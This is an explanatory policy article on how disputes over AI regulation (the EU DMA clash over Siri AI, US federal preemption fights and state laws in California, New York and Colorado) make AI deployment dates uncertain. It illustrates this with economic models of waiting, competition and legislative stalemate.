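# How political conflict over AI regulation makes AI deployment timelines uncertain

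## What deployment timelines are and how regulation enters them

An AI deployment timeline is a forecast of when an AI system will be in use at a stated scale in a stated place. Governments, AI companies and advocacy groups disagree over what the rules for such systems should be and who may write them, which can change that date or make it harder to predict. Siri AI, an Apple assistant that draws on a user's messages, emails and photos, is a current example. According to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026), Apple scheduled it to launch in beta with the iPhone software iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, but not in the European Union. On December 8, trend.at's *KI-Siri* (2026) reported that EU users still had it only on Apple's computers, not on iPhones or iPads.

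### From capability to use

A capability timeline is a forecast of when an AI system that can do a given task will first exist. That date can be years earlier than the date in the deployment timeline. Forecasters can use test scores to judge what a model can do, but they need evidence about sales, licences and working habits to judge whether anyone uses it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize this distinction. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates their scheme with legal research. Creating the next version of a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and convincing law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation by Narayanan, divides the sequence further, into capabilities, products,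 early adoption and adaptation. His examples are language models for capabilities, an AI code editor for products, and individuals making simple apps with AI for early adoption. He warns that evaluating a model does not show whether the products built on it are useful.

For regulation it helps to mark off the stages by events that a public authority can hold up.

| Stage | What has happened when it is complete | Public decisions that act on it |
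|---|---|---|
| Capability exists | A developer has a system that can do the task | Export controls on chips, building permits for data centers, rules on training models |
| Developer releases | Customers in a given market can get the system | Testing and disclosure rules for models, data protection law, competition law |
| Buyers adopt | Some firms, agencies or households use it | Sector licences (medicine, finance, transport), liability law, public purchasing rules |
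| Use reaches scale | A stated share of the work or the population depends on it | Building permits for further data centers, permits for vehicle fleets, labour law |

Export controls restrict which foreign buyers may obtain a technology. They can affect deployment well before release, because a developer without enough advanced chips may train its model late or not at all. At the release stage, most rules on models are still voluntary ones that companies set for themselves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law. Older laws not written for AI also apply at release, such as data protection rules (Euronews, *Data protection rules slow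 LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, 2026) and the competition law at issue in the Siri AI dispute.

Countries regulate AI at different stages. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a British policy of regulating AI at the point of use, through existing regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority, while the EU also regulates the development of the most capable models. A British bank may therefore be free to buy an AI system but unsure which uses its regulator will allow. The British government acknowledged in its 2021 AI strategy that sector regulators might contradict one another or overlap. In the EU, a dispute over developers' duties can delay a product before it reaches banks.

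By the last stage, AI use differs widely between places, and regulation explains only some of the differences. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Income, internet access and language also vary across those regions. Even a system on sale everywhere can take years to change how people work. The writer Scott Alexander calls this lag the "diffusion gap" when it concerns knowledge work as a whole.

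The stages overlap, so delays do not simply add up. A developer can apply for a building permit while it trains a model. If the permit and the chips for the building both come a year late, the late permit adds no further delay. A delay in one stage postpones deployment only when everything else is ready before that stage is finished.

### Strict rules and unsettled rules

Regulatory stringency is how much a known rule requires of those it covers. Regulatory uncertainty is not knowing which rule will apply, when, or how officials will enforce it. People often conflate the two as "regulation", but the two affect a forecast differently.

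In a hypothetical case, a diagnostic system is expected to reach hospitals in 2030 on ordinary business grounds, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one year. A strict rule that everyone knows about and that requires exactly one more year of testing would move the expected date to 2031. The standard deviation would stay at one year, because the extra year is certain and the hospitals can plan around it.

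If that rule were instead a bill that would add five years and had a one-in-five chance of passing, the expected delay would still be one year (0.2 × 5 = 1). But the actual delay would be either zero or five years, with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 5² − 1²), or two years. If the bill's passage were independent of the ordinary business obstacles, the combined standard deviation would be √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 years. The expected date would still be 2031, but the standard deviation would have more than doubled.

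Under the bill, the system has a four-in-five chance of arriving on its ordinary schedule, in which case the release dates would show no trace of the bill. So forecasters may have faced great uncertainty even if most releases turned out to be on time. Conversely, a long delay may look like the result of political turmoil when it was caused by a strict rule that everybody had known about for years.

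Real cases are more complicated than the arithmetic. A strict rule also widens the range if compliance takes an unpredictable time, as when an agency reviews applications without a deadline. An unsettled rule can delay the expected date even if it never takes effect, because a firm may gain by postponing a costly step until it knows more (the option value of waiting). One election or court ruling can settle several questions at once, so that delays at different stages rise and fall together. A forecaster who treats the stages as independent will then usually give too narrow a range. For example, when two delays each have a standard deviation of two years, the standard deviation of their total is about 2.8 years if they are independent and four years if they are perfectly correlated.

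A law can be in force while its requirements are still disputed. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) obliges the largest platforms to give competitors the same access as their own services. The DMA clearly covers Apple's phones, but Apple and the European Commission, the EU's executive, disagree about what equal access means for an assistant that can read messages and operate other apps. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple objects to an "extreme interpretation" under which any rival assistant would get direct access to private data. Apple had proposed launching Siri AI at once and phasing in, over 18 months, an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent, through which rivals would reach the same features. The Commission refused, and Apple then announced that it had no timeline for a European release on phones and tablets.

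Elsewhere, the law itself does not exist yet. Britain elected a government in 2024 that had promised legislation on the most powerful AI systems, but Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it had yet to deliver. A developer planning a British release then knew that a law might come, but not what it would contain or when it would arrive.

Such questions stay open partly because of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Two reasonable legislators can read the same evidence and disagree on whether to act this year. Many people have money or power at stake, but this disagreement would keep some rules unsettled even if nobody did.

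### The parties and their aims

Most AI companies want a single set of rules for as large a market as possible, but they disagree about how strict the rules should be. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, while Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have funded political groups that oppose strict state AI laws. Companies' commercial interests influence their views on regulation as much as their philosophy does. Apple resists the DMA's access rule, while a company that wants to offer iPhone users its own assistant stands to gain from it.

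The laws that these companies dispute often single out frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Because the capabilities of the best models keep changing, legislators have mostly defined the category by something they can measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The California law sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A model between the two thresholds can face the heavier duties in Europe and none of the frontier duties in California, and a developer may not know whether its next model will cross a threshold until it has planned the training run.

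In the United States, the conflict is as much about which level of government should regulate AI as about what the rules should be. The federal government under President Trump has sought light regulation, a lead over China, and a national policy that displaces state AI laws. The legal means of displacing them is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can preempt state laws with or without setting a federal standard in their place. Until Congress or the courts settle the matter, a company has to decide whether to spend money complying with a state law that may not survive. Preemption could therefore loosen the rules eventually but make them harder to predict while the fight over it lasts.

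State legislators want to keep their power to regulate AI, particularly while Congress is not acting. Their bills tend to respond to harms that residents already complain about. Ritchie and colleagues cite an early California law that required automated agents to identify themselves to people online, and note that fake intimate images were another common concern. Large states can influence what developers release in other states, because a developer will rarely build a separate product for each one.

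The EU wants common rules across its 27 members, protection of fundamental rights, and digital markets that the largest firms cannot close to rivals. Predictability was also an early aim, and the EU's 2018 plan on AI called for an "appropriate and predictable" framework. In the Siri AI dispute, the Commission has presented firmness as a form of predictability. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier calling EU law "non-negotiable" and comparing the Commission to a police officer who exempts no driver from the speed limit.

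Safety advocates worry most about severe harm from the most capable systems, including misuse for weapons and loss of human control. They ask for disclosure, testing before release, and in some cases a halt to training stronger models, so their demands mainly affect the early stages. Labour and consumer groups concentrate on the later stages. Unions want a say over automation at work and sometimes a guaranteed human role, such as a driver in an automated truck. Consumer groups want protection against unfair decisions, loss of privacy and harm to children. Local residents, who may have no view on AI itself, object to a data center's use of power and water or to driverless cars on their street, and a town council can act on those objections without waiting for a national policy.

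These groups can oppose the same bill but want opposite things in its place. A union and a safety organisation may both oppose preemption, then disagree as soon as someone drafts the federal standard. This makes it easier to predict that a proposal will meet opposition than what will replace it.

### What the evidence has to separate

Measuring how much delay and uncertainty comes from the conflict itself requires three dates for the same product: the date it would arrive with only ordinary business obstacles, the date it would arrive under a rule that everyone knew in advance, and the date it would arrive under that rule while the parties were still fighting over it. The rule accounts for the difference between the first two dates, and the conflict accounts for any further shift and any widening of the range of possible dates. Only one of these dates ever occurs, so researchers have to infer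 the others from comparisons.

Siri AI offers an unusually good way to separate the DMA's effect from other causes of delay. Some of the European wait would have happened under any law, since iPhone in Canada listed English at launch and five more languages for October, but neither German nor Italian. Yet Europeans can use Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. Trend.at explains that this is because the EU has not classed Apple as a gatekeeper for those devices. The company, the languages and the data protection law are the same across all the devices and only the DMA's application differs, so Siri AI's absence from phones and tablets must come from the DMA or the dispute over it.

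Dividing the delay between those two is much harder. Apple's 18 months might roughly measure the engineering that the rule requires, but Apple is an interested party, and Regnier described the plan as a request for an exemption rather than an attempt to comply. He also insisted that the decision to hold Siri AI back was "Apple's and Apple's only". Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, reports the view of the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman that Apple was using the delay to put pressure on the Commission, and that the best case as of early October was about five more months. Van Genabith himself acknowledged that the launch might never come. If Gurman is right, part of the delay comes from bargaining that would not have happened if the rule's meaning had been agreed. In December, Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, was still promising to bring the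 assistant to everyone but gave no date.

Conflict can also bring a deployment date forward. While British ministers put off their promised law, developers could release models in Britain without meeting its terms. A campaign that stalls a strict bill has the same effect for as long as it succeeds. An estimate that counts only products that arrived late will therefore overstate how much conflict delays deployment.

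Apple and the Commission each gain if European customers blame the other, so their explanations deserve some caution. A comparison like the one between the phone and the Mac is better evidence, because neither side arranged it to make its case.

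## Theory: why unsettled rules change when firms act

A firm facing an unsettled rule can launch its product now or wait until the rule is settled. Economists have modelled this choice since around 1980, usually for investments in factories and machinery. Their reasoning also applies to AI products, although software is easier to withdraw than a factory and AI developers have more reason to hurry.

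### The option value of waiting

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (working paper 1980, journal article 1983), Ben Bernanke considered an investor who cannot undo a project after paying for it and who learns more about its returns over time. Waiting means losing some output, but it may bring news that the project is bad. Bernanke showed that the investor should commit only if the output lost by waiting exceeds the probability that the next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. It can therefore be worth postponing a project even if it is profitable on average.

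*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) developed the theory through an analogy with financial options. An option to buy a share gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy it at a set price. A firm that has not yet launched a product holds a similar right, and gives up that right when it launches. The option value of waiting is the value of keeping that right.

Suppose that launching an AI product costs 100, which the firm cannot recover. The product will be worth 160 under light rules and 60 under strict ones. The two are equally likely, the legislature will decide in a year, and the firm discounts future money at 10% a year. Launching now yields 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 60 − 100, or 10 on average. If the firm waits, it will launch only under light rules, which yields 0.5 × (160 − 100) / 1.1, or about 27 on average, so waiting is the better choice.

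If the firm instead knew that the product would be worth 110, it would launch at once, because it would make 10 by launching now but only 9.1 by waiting a year. The average value is 110 in both cases, so uncertainty alone caused the delay.

Bernanke's rule explains where the gain comes from. Postponing a profit of 10 by a year costs the firm 0.9, but gives it an even chance of avoiding a loss of 40. That chance is worth 18.2 today, so waiting gains the firm 17.3.

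An unsettled rule mainly delays products that the strict version would make unprofitable. If the product in this example were worth 100 under strict rules instead of 60, the firm would break even at worst. It would launch at once, even without knowing which rules were coming, because launching would be worth 30 and waiting 27. Raising the product's value under light rules does much less to speed up the launch. If the product were still worth 60 under strict rules, it would have to be worth 540 under light rules before the firm stopped waiting.

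Even a small chance of strict rules can delay a launch. In this example, the firm is indifferent between launching and waiting when that chance is 12%. A bill with a 20% chance of passing would therefore make it wait, and if the bill failed, as it probably would, the product would still arrive a year late. If the chance were 50%, a forecaster would have to allow for only two outcomes, a launch in a year or no launch at all.

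Whether a firm waits depends on how soon it expects the rules to be settled. Bernanke noted that uncertainty does not affect the decision if nothing is likely to reduce it soon. In the example, discounting alone gives the firm little reason to hurry, so it would wait up to eleven years for the legislature to decide. If each year of waiting also cut the product's value under light rules by a tenth, the firm would wait two years but not three.

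Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, applied this reasoning to a single policy decision. In her numerical example, a firm pays tax at 25% and knows that in six months the rate will change to either 15% or 35%. The firm immediately stops investing and holds back its projects until it knows the new rate, then carries out many of them at once, on a larger scale if the rate is low. Stokey cites a cross-country study by Julio and Yook, who found that firms invest substantially less in election years. If AI firms behave similarly, their launches should bunch together after a vote or a court ruling, making up part of the lost time.

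Stokey also found that a firm may wait for a tax cut that it knows is coming. Similarly, a company might hold back a product in a state with a strict AI law if it knew Congress would override the law the following year.

### Rivals and deadlines

All of this assumes the opportunity will still be there after the wait. Stokey's firm can save up projects because nobody else can take them. If several firms could carry out the same project, she argues, they would compete to be first and nobody would wait.

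In the launch example, suppose waiting a year lets rivals take part of the 160. If they take 38, waiting yields 0.5 × 22 / 1.1, or 10, the same as launching now. If they take more, the firm launches now, although it still has a 50% chance of losing 40.

Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, modeled this conflict for two firms and a market whose value fluctuates continuously. The first firm to enter gains an advantage that may last. It cannot wait for the moment that suits it best, because its rival would enter first, so it enters as soon as leading becomes better than following. The second firm no longer has a rival to beat, so it can wait until the timing suits it best.

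The table applies their equations to illustrative numbers: a 4% interest rate, no expected growth, and a market in which the first firm keeps 70% of the earnings once both firms have entered. Volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly change in the market's value. Each entry shows what the market would be worth to a sole supplier when the firm launches, as a multiple of the launch cost.

| | Volatility of 20% | Volatility of 40% |
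|---|---|---|
| Firm with no rival | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| First of two rivals | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Second of two rivals | 6.7 | 12.4 |

The firm with no rival waits until the benefits are at least twice the cost. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, had already found that waiting this long can be the best choice for "surprisingly reasonable" numbers. The first of two rivals to invest hardly waits at all, and doubling the volatility barely changes its decision. Mason and Weeds found cases where greater uncertainty makes the leader invest earlier. A new law changes a market's value in one jump, so these multiples do not apply directly to a regulatory dispute, but the difference between leaders and followers probably does.

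Developers of AI models are often in the leader's position. Users who get used to a competitor's chatbot may not come back, and a developer can withdraw a model from a country more cheaply than a manufacturer can abandon a factory. A hospital, by contrast, loses few patients to a neighbour that buys a diagnostic system a year earlier, and it can still buy the system next year, probably in a better version. It also has to spend money connecting the system to its patient records and retraining staff, which it cannot recover if the regulator later objects. A bank that automates its lending decisions faces much the same choice. An unsettled rule may therefore hold back adoption, which is harder to observe, while leaving release dates almost unchanged.

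Apple held Siri AI back in the EU even though it competes with other AI developers. Rivals cannot yet offer an assistant with the same access to an iPhone, because Apple and the Commission are disputing that access. Apple therefore probably loses less by waiting than would a developer whose users can switch by opening another app.

Some firms can avoid the choice between launching and waiting by starting small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a limited pilot or wait. The firm is uncertain about how quickly the best AI systems will improve, but the reasoning is similar for uncertainty about rules. When the spread of possible outcomes widens but the average stays the same, waiting and piloting become more valuable, while the value of deploying fully right away does not change.

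Suppose that, in the launch example, rivals would take 50 of the 160 if the firm waited. Waiting would then yield 4.5, and launching would yield 10. A pilot that cost 5 and kept the firm's place in the market would yield about 22, so the firm would run the pilot and put off the full launch. A forecaster who counted any use as deployment would conclude that the unsettled rule had no effect. Tewari also found that a firm should deploy at once if its system is modular enough, with parts it can replace separately.

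An approaching rule can also lead firms to launch sooner. Legislators sometimes exempt products that are already on the market when a law takes effect. If the firm in the example were sure of such an exemption, launching now would yield 60 instead of 10, and it would no longer wait. Even a 35% chance that the strict rules would exempt existing products would be enough to make it launch now. A firm might also launch early in the hope that legislators will hesitate to ban a product that millions of voters use. The same bill can thus speed up some launches and delay others, and an average across products would hide both effects.

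A common argument for regulation is that clear rules reduce uncertainty. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) makes it in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* as part of his criticism of governments that drop safety rules to win an AI race, writing that "uncertain liability creates paralysis". But clarity speeds up deployment only when the rule still allows a profit. In the launch example, the firm launches at once if the clear rule leaves the product worth 110. If the clear rule is the strict one, the firm never launches, whereas under the unsettled rule it had an even chance of launching in a year. Uncertain liability is also more likely to paralyze hospitals than developers in a race.

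Uncertainty may also affect research differently from deployment. The economist Nicholas Bloom concluded that uncertainty reduces investment and hiring in the short run, but found some evidence that it may stimulate innovation in the longer run. If this holds for AI, a political dispute could delay the use of AI systems without delaying the development of better ones, which would widen the gap between the capability and deployment timelines.

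### When slower adoption is better

A firm that waits protects itself from losses, but an AI system can also harm people who neither sell nor buy it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous.

In the model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster but has some probability of causing a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. In that case, every sector using it suffers damage, which is larger the more capable the technology has become. Most sectors would then want to return to the old technology, but some cannot.

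Nobody knows at the outset whether a disaster is coming, but people think it less likely with each year that passes without one. If the initial probability is p and a coming disaster arrives at a rate of λ per year, the probability that one is still coming after t years without one is p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p). With an initial probability of 20% and an average arrival time of 20 years, it falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

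A sector should adopt once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. This loss is the chance of a disaster at that moment, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the loss if it cannot. This rule is close to Bernanke's, except that the decision-maker counts everyone's losses. So sectors with little potential for harm should adopt first, and adoption should speed up as the fear of disaster fades.

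In their numerical example, half of the sectors cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. They set the initial probability of harm at 20% because the median expert in one survey put existential risk from AI at about 10%, and they wanted to include lesser harms. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

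A technology that improves faster can spread more slowly if its potential damage is large. That damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little. Where the damage would be smaller than the sector's output from the new technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

These figures are not forecasts. In the example, the new technology starts no better than the old one, so early adopters would take on the risk for no immediate gain. In the slower-growth case, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that no sector should adopt the technology for about the first 18 years. Much of the 40 years therefore comes from the starting point and not from the danger. An AI system that already outperformed the existing method would justify earlier adoption.

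Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning matters even more. They assume that people find out about the danger at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. If harms are discovered only through use, a regulator who forbids use will learn little from the delay. They acknowledge that this might justify experiments in a few sectors. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, include testing in their model. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires a supervised trial, and after a trial decides whether to release the system or withdraw it.

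In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-made disinformation that harms democracy, and so adopt early in a sector that ought to wait. A uniform tax would slow adoption but could not correct the order. In the model, regulators could improve the outcome by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. A firm could plan around such a rule if it believed the date would not change.

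The case for waiting is weaker if regulators overestimate the damage. Lowering the initial disaster probability from 20% to 5% in the same formula reduces the time to full adoption from about 43 years to about 24. Two regulators who disagreed only about that probability would set dates almost two decades apart, and a firm that did not know which of them would prevail would be uncertain about the date by the same amount.

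*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) examines how anyone could estimate such damages in advance. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and only have to work out how often a new drug causes it. With the most advanced AI, analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong. They may give too much weight to an implausible catastrophe, or look only at past accidents and miss a new kind.

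Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers have had to make similar estimates for terrorism, including their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Independent estimates could reduce exaggerated fears as well as raise concern where people are complacent. The difficulty of measuring the damage is therefore a reason to doubt any precise adoption date, but it is not by itself a reason to expect faster adoption.

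### Why the rules come late

Disagreement about risk can keep a legislature from acting, but legislatures also delay for years when everyone agrees that something must be done. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1989; journal version 1991), Alesina and Drazen studied such delays in countries with large budget deficits and high inflation. All sides knew that taxes had to rise, but they disagreed about who should pay, and each held out hoping another would give in.

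Alesina and Drazen treat such a dispute as a war of attrition, a model biologists use for two animals fighting over a prize. Both sides suffer while the stalemate lasts, and the side that concedes bears the larger share of the burden. Neither knows how much the stalemate is hurting the other. Each side holds out as long as the gain from winning, multiplied by the chance that the other is about to concede, exceeds the harm from waiting.

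If a group gains 50 from winning and loses 2 for each month of stalemate, it should hold out while it thinks its opponent has more than a 4% chance (2/50) of conceding in the coming month. This chance, given that the opponent has not conceded yet, is called the hazard rate. The group's estimate of it starts high, because the opponent may be weak. Each month without a concession makes the opponent seem tougher, so the estimate falls, and the group concedes once it drops below 4%.

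The delay is longer when the loser would bear a much larger share of the burden, and shorter when the stalemate hurts more. If both sides bore equal shares, they would settle at once. They would also settle at once if everyone knew which side was suffering more, because that side would see no point in holding out. A war of attrition lasts only while the parties cannot tell who will give in first, so an outside observer who knows no more than they do cannot predict when it will end.

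The eventual settlement may look much like one that a party rejected earlier. Alesina and Drazen note that Raymond Poincaré's 1926 programme, which stabilized France's finances, closely resembled his 1924 plan. In *Who Adjusts and When?* (2006), Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi used the model to guide a study of a large sample of countries. They found that governments are more likely to carry out such reforms during crises, at the start of a term, and when one party controls both the executive and the legislature. Even if forecasters can't predict the date of a settlement, they can raise its odds at such moments.

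Alesina and Drazen expect a war of attrition wherever a policy change has strong distributional consequences, and AI rules often do. The Siri AI dispute fits this pattern quite well. Apple wants to sell its assistant in Europe, the Commission presumably does not want to be blamed for its absence, and neither can be sure how long the other will hold out.

The model fits less well when one side prefers to have no law. A company that saves money every month that a bill fails to pass loses nothing by holding out, so it has no reason to concede, however unlikely its opponents are to give up. The dispute can then end only if the other side gives up or an outside event, such as a serious accident or a decisive election, changes what each side stands to gain.

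Even without a federal law, American states can pass their own AI laws. Once they do, a company has to comply with several different sets of rules, which gives it a reason to accept a federal compromise it would otherwise refuse. State legislators who like their own laws then become the ones who gain from a stalemate in Congress. This may help explain why federal bills to override state AI laws have failed, though a simple lack of votes could also explain it.

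Rules can also come late without any stalemate. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes the "pacing problem", in which technology often advances too quickly for laws to keep up. Even if every legislator agreed on an AI law, it could be out of date by the time it took effect. A political settlement that ended a war of attrition would therefore not solve this problem.

A long stalemate may delay fewer launches than a vote or court ruling that is only months away. Stokey extended her model to a policy change that could come at any time, and found that a firm does not save up projects if the chance of a change in any given period is low enough. A developer that expects no decision for many years has little to gain by waiting, so it will act on its best guess about the eventual rules. But it may have to change or withdraw the product if strict rules eventually pass, so the deployment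 timeline stays uncertain even after launch.

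## Case history: the US dispute over who may regulate AI

Congress has debated since May 2025 whether to override state AI laws, and by early December 2026 it had passed no law on the subject. Meanwhile the president, federal agencies, state legislatures and courts all changed what companies could expect. The start dates of legal duties have moved often, but it is harder to establish whether AI product launch dates moved with them.

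### From moratorium to executive order

In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's budget bill, which the House passed on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, whereas most other legislation needs 60 of its 100 votes. But a budget bill has to concern federal money, so the Senate version tied the moratorium to federal funding. States would have had to choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving broadband grants from a $42 billion programme, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's leading Democrat.

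The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Cantwell said in her statement that its opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also opposed it until she agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year version that exempted certain state laws. Inside Privacy reports that the deal collapsed during the final round of voting. Blackburn then joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so on July 1.

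That count makes the result look more certain than it was. As The Markup (2025) explained, the Republicans' majority was so slim that a handful of dissenters could defeat the moratorium with the Democrats' help. Once the dissenters and Democrats had enough votes, other Republicans had little reason to stay on the losing side. Shortly before the vote, a forecaster would have had to treat a five-year moratorium as a real possibility.

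Republicans tried again in November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" that month, and supporters hoped to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress can hardly refuse to pass. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, but that his party was looking at other places (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*).

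Nine days later, Trump signed an order that pursued the same aim without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) relied on lawsuits, grants and federal agencies. It gave the attorney general 30 days to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to some of the broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

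Those 90 days ended on March 11, 2026. The FTC did not vote until July 1, and then only to seek comments on a draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under the draft, federal rules would displace a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. At the end of November, it was still unclear whether a court would rule on the theory before Congress acted.

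The order therefore left companies still unsure which state laws would survive. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

### Narrower bills in 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use them. In return, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as foreseeable risks of more than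 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day.

Outside auditors licensed by a federal centre for AI standards would have inspected these developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) expected twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called its preemption clause a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported further objections made over the next ten days. NetChoice, a technology industry group, feared that the audits would expose trade secrets.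 The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no", and the conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter". Removing the audits might have pleased NetChoice, but they were one of the features that safety groups liked.

Accounts differed on which laws the draft would override. The Washington Examiner wrote that a new Illinois bill on the largest AI models would survive, but Trahan's office listed Illinois with California and New York as states whose frontier safety laws the draft would "federalize". Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

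On July 23 the sponsors introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements, which include audits and incident reports, increase with the size of the developer (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. ARI welcomed the improvement but still wanted "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

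LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill in committee. In a summary published on November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would stand. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Over 17 months, the proposals before Congress went from a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation to a federal minimum that states may exceed. A developer that had counted on the ban would have prepared for the wrong rules. This shift has made a sweeping ban less likely, but a federal minimum also creates uncertainty, because a developer might have to wait for a court to decide whether a given state law is stricter than the minimum or merely different.

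Passing the FRONTIER Act would also do little for firms that buy AI. The bill sets federal duties for companies that build AI models but leaves states free to regulate deployers and users, such as employers that screen job applicants with AI. These firms would face the same state rules as before.

### What the states did meanwhile

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, release a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act creates similar duties and, according to AI Law Tracker, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law requires developers to get state approval before a launch. A developer that already writes such reports can publish one on launch day, so SB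 53 probably affected the documents released with a model more than the launch date. The RAISE Act could have affected launches in 2026 only if developers acted on it early.

Colorado's AI Act was more ambitious, and its start date moved repeatedly. It covered AI tools that play a substantial part in decisions about people's jobs, loans, health care and similar matters. The dates in the table come from Lowenstein Sandler, LexBlog, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), and Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

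| Date | Event | When companies could then expect enforceable duties |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs the AI Act | February 2026 |
| August 2025 | A special session of the legislature postpones it | June 30, 2026 |
| April 27, 2026 | A federal court suspends enforcement | Two weeks after a later ruling in xAI's lawsuit |
| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs a narrower replacement | January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it |
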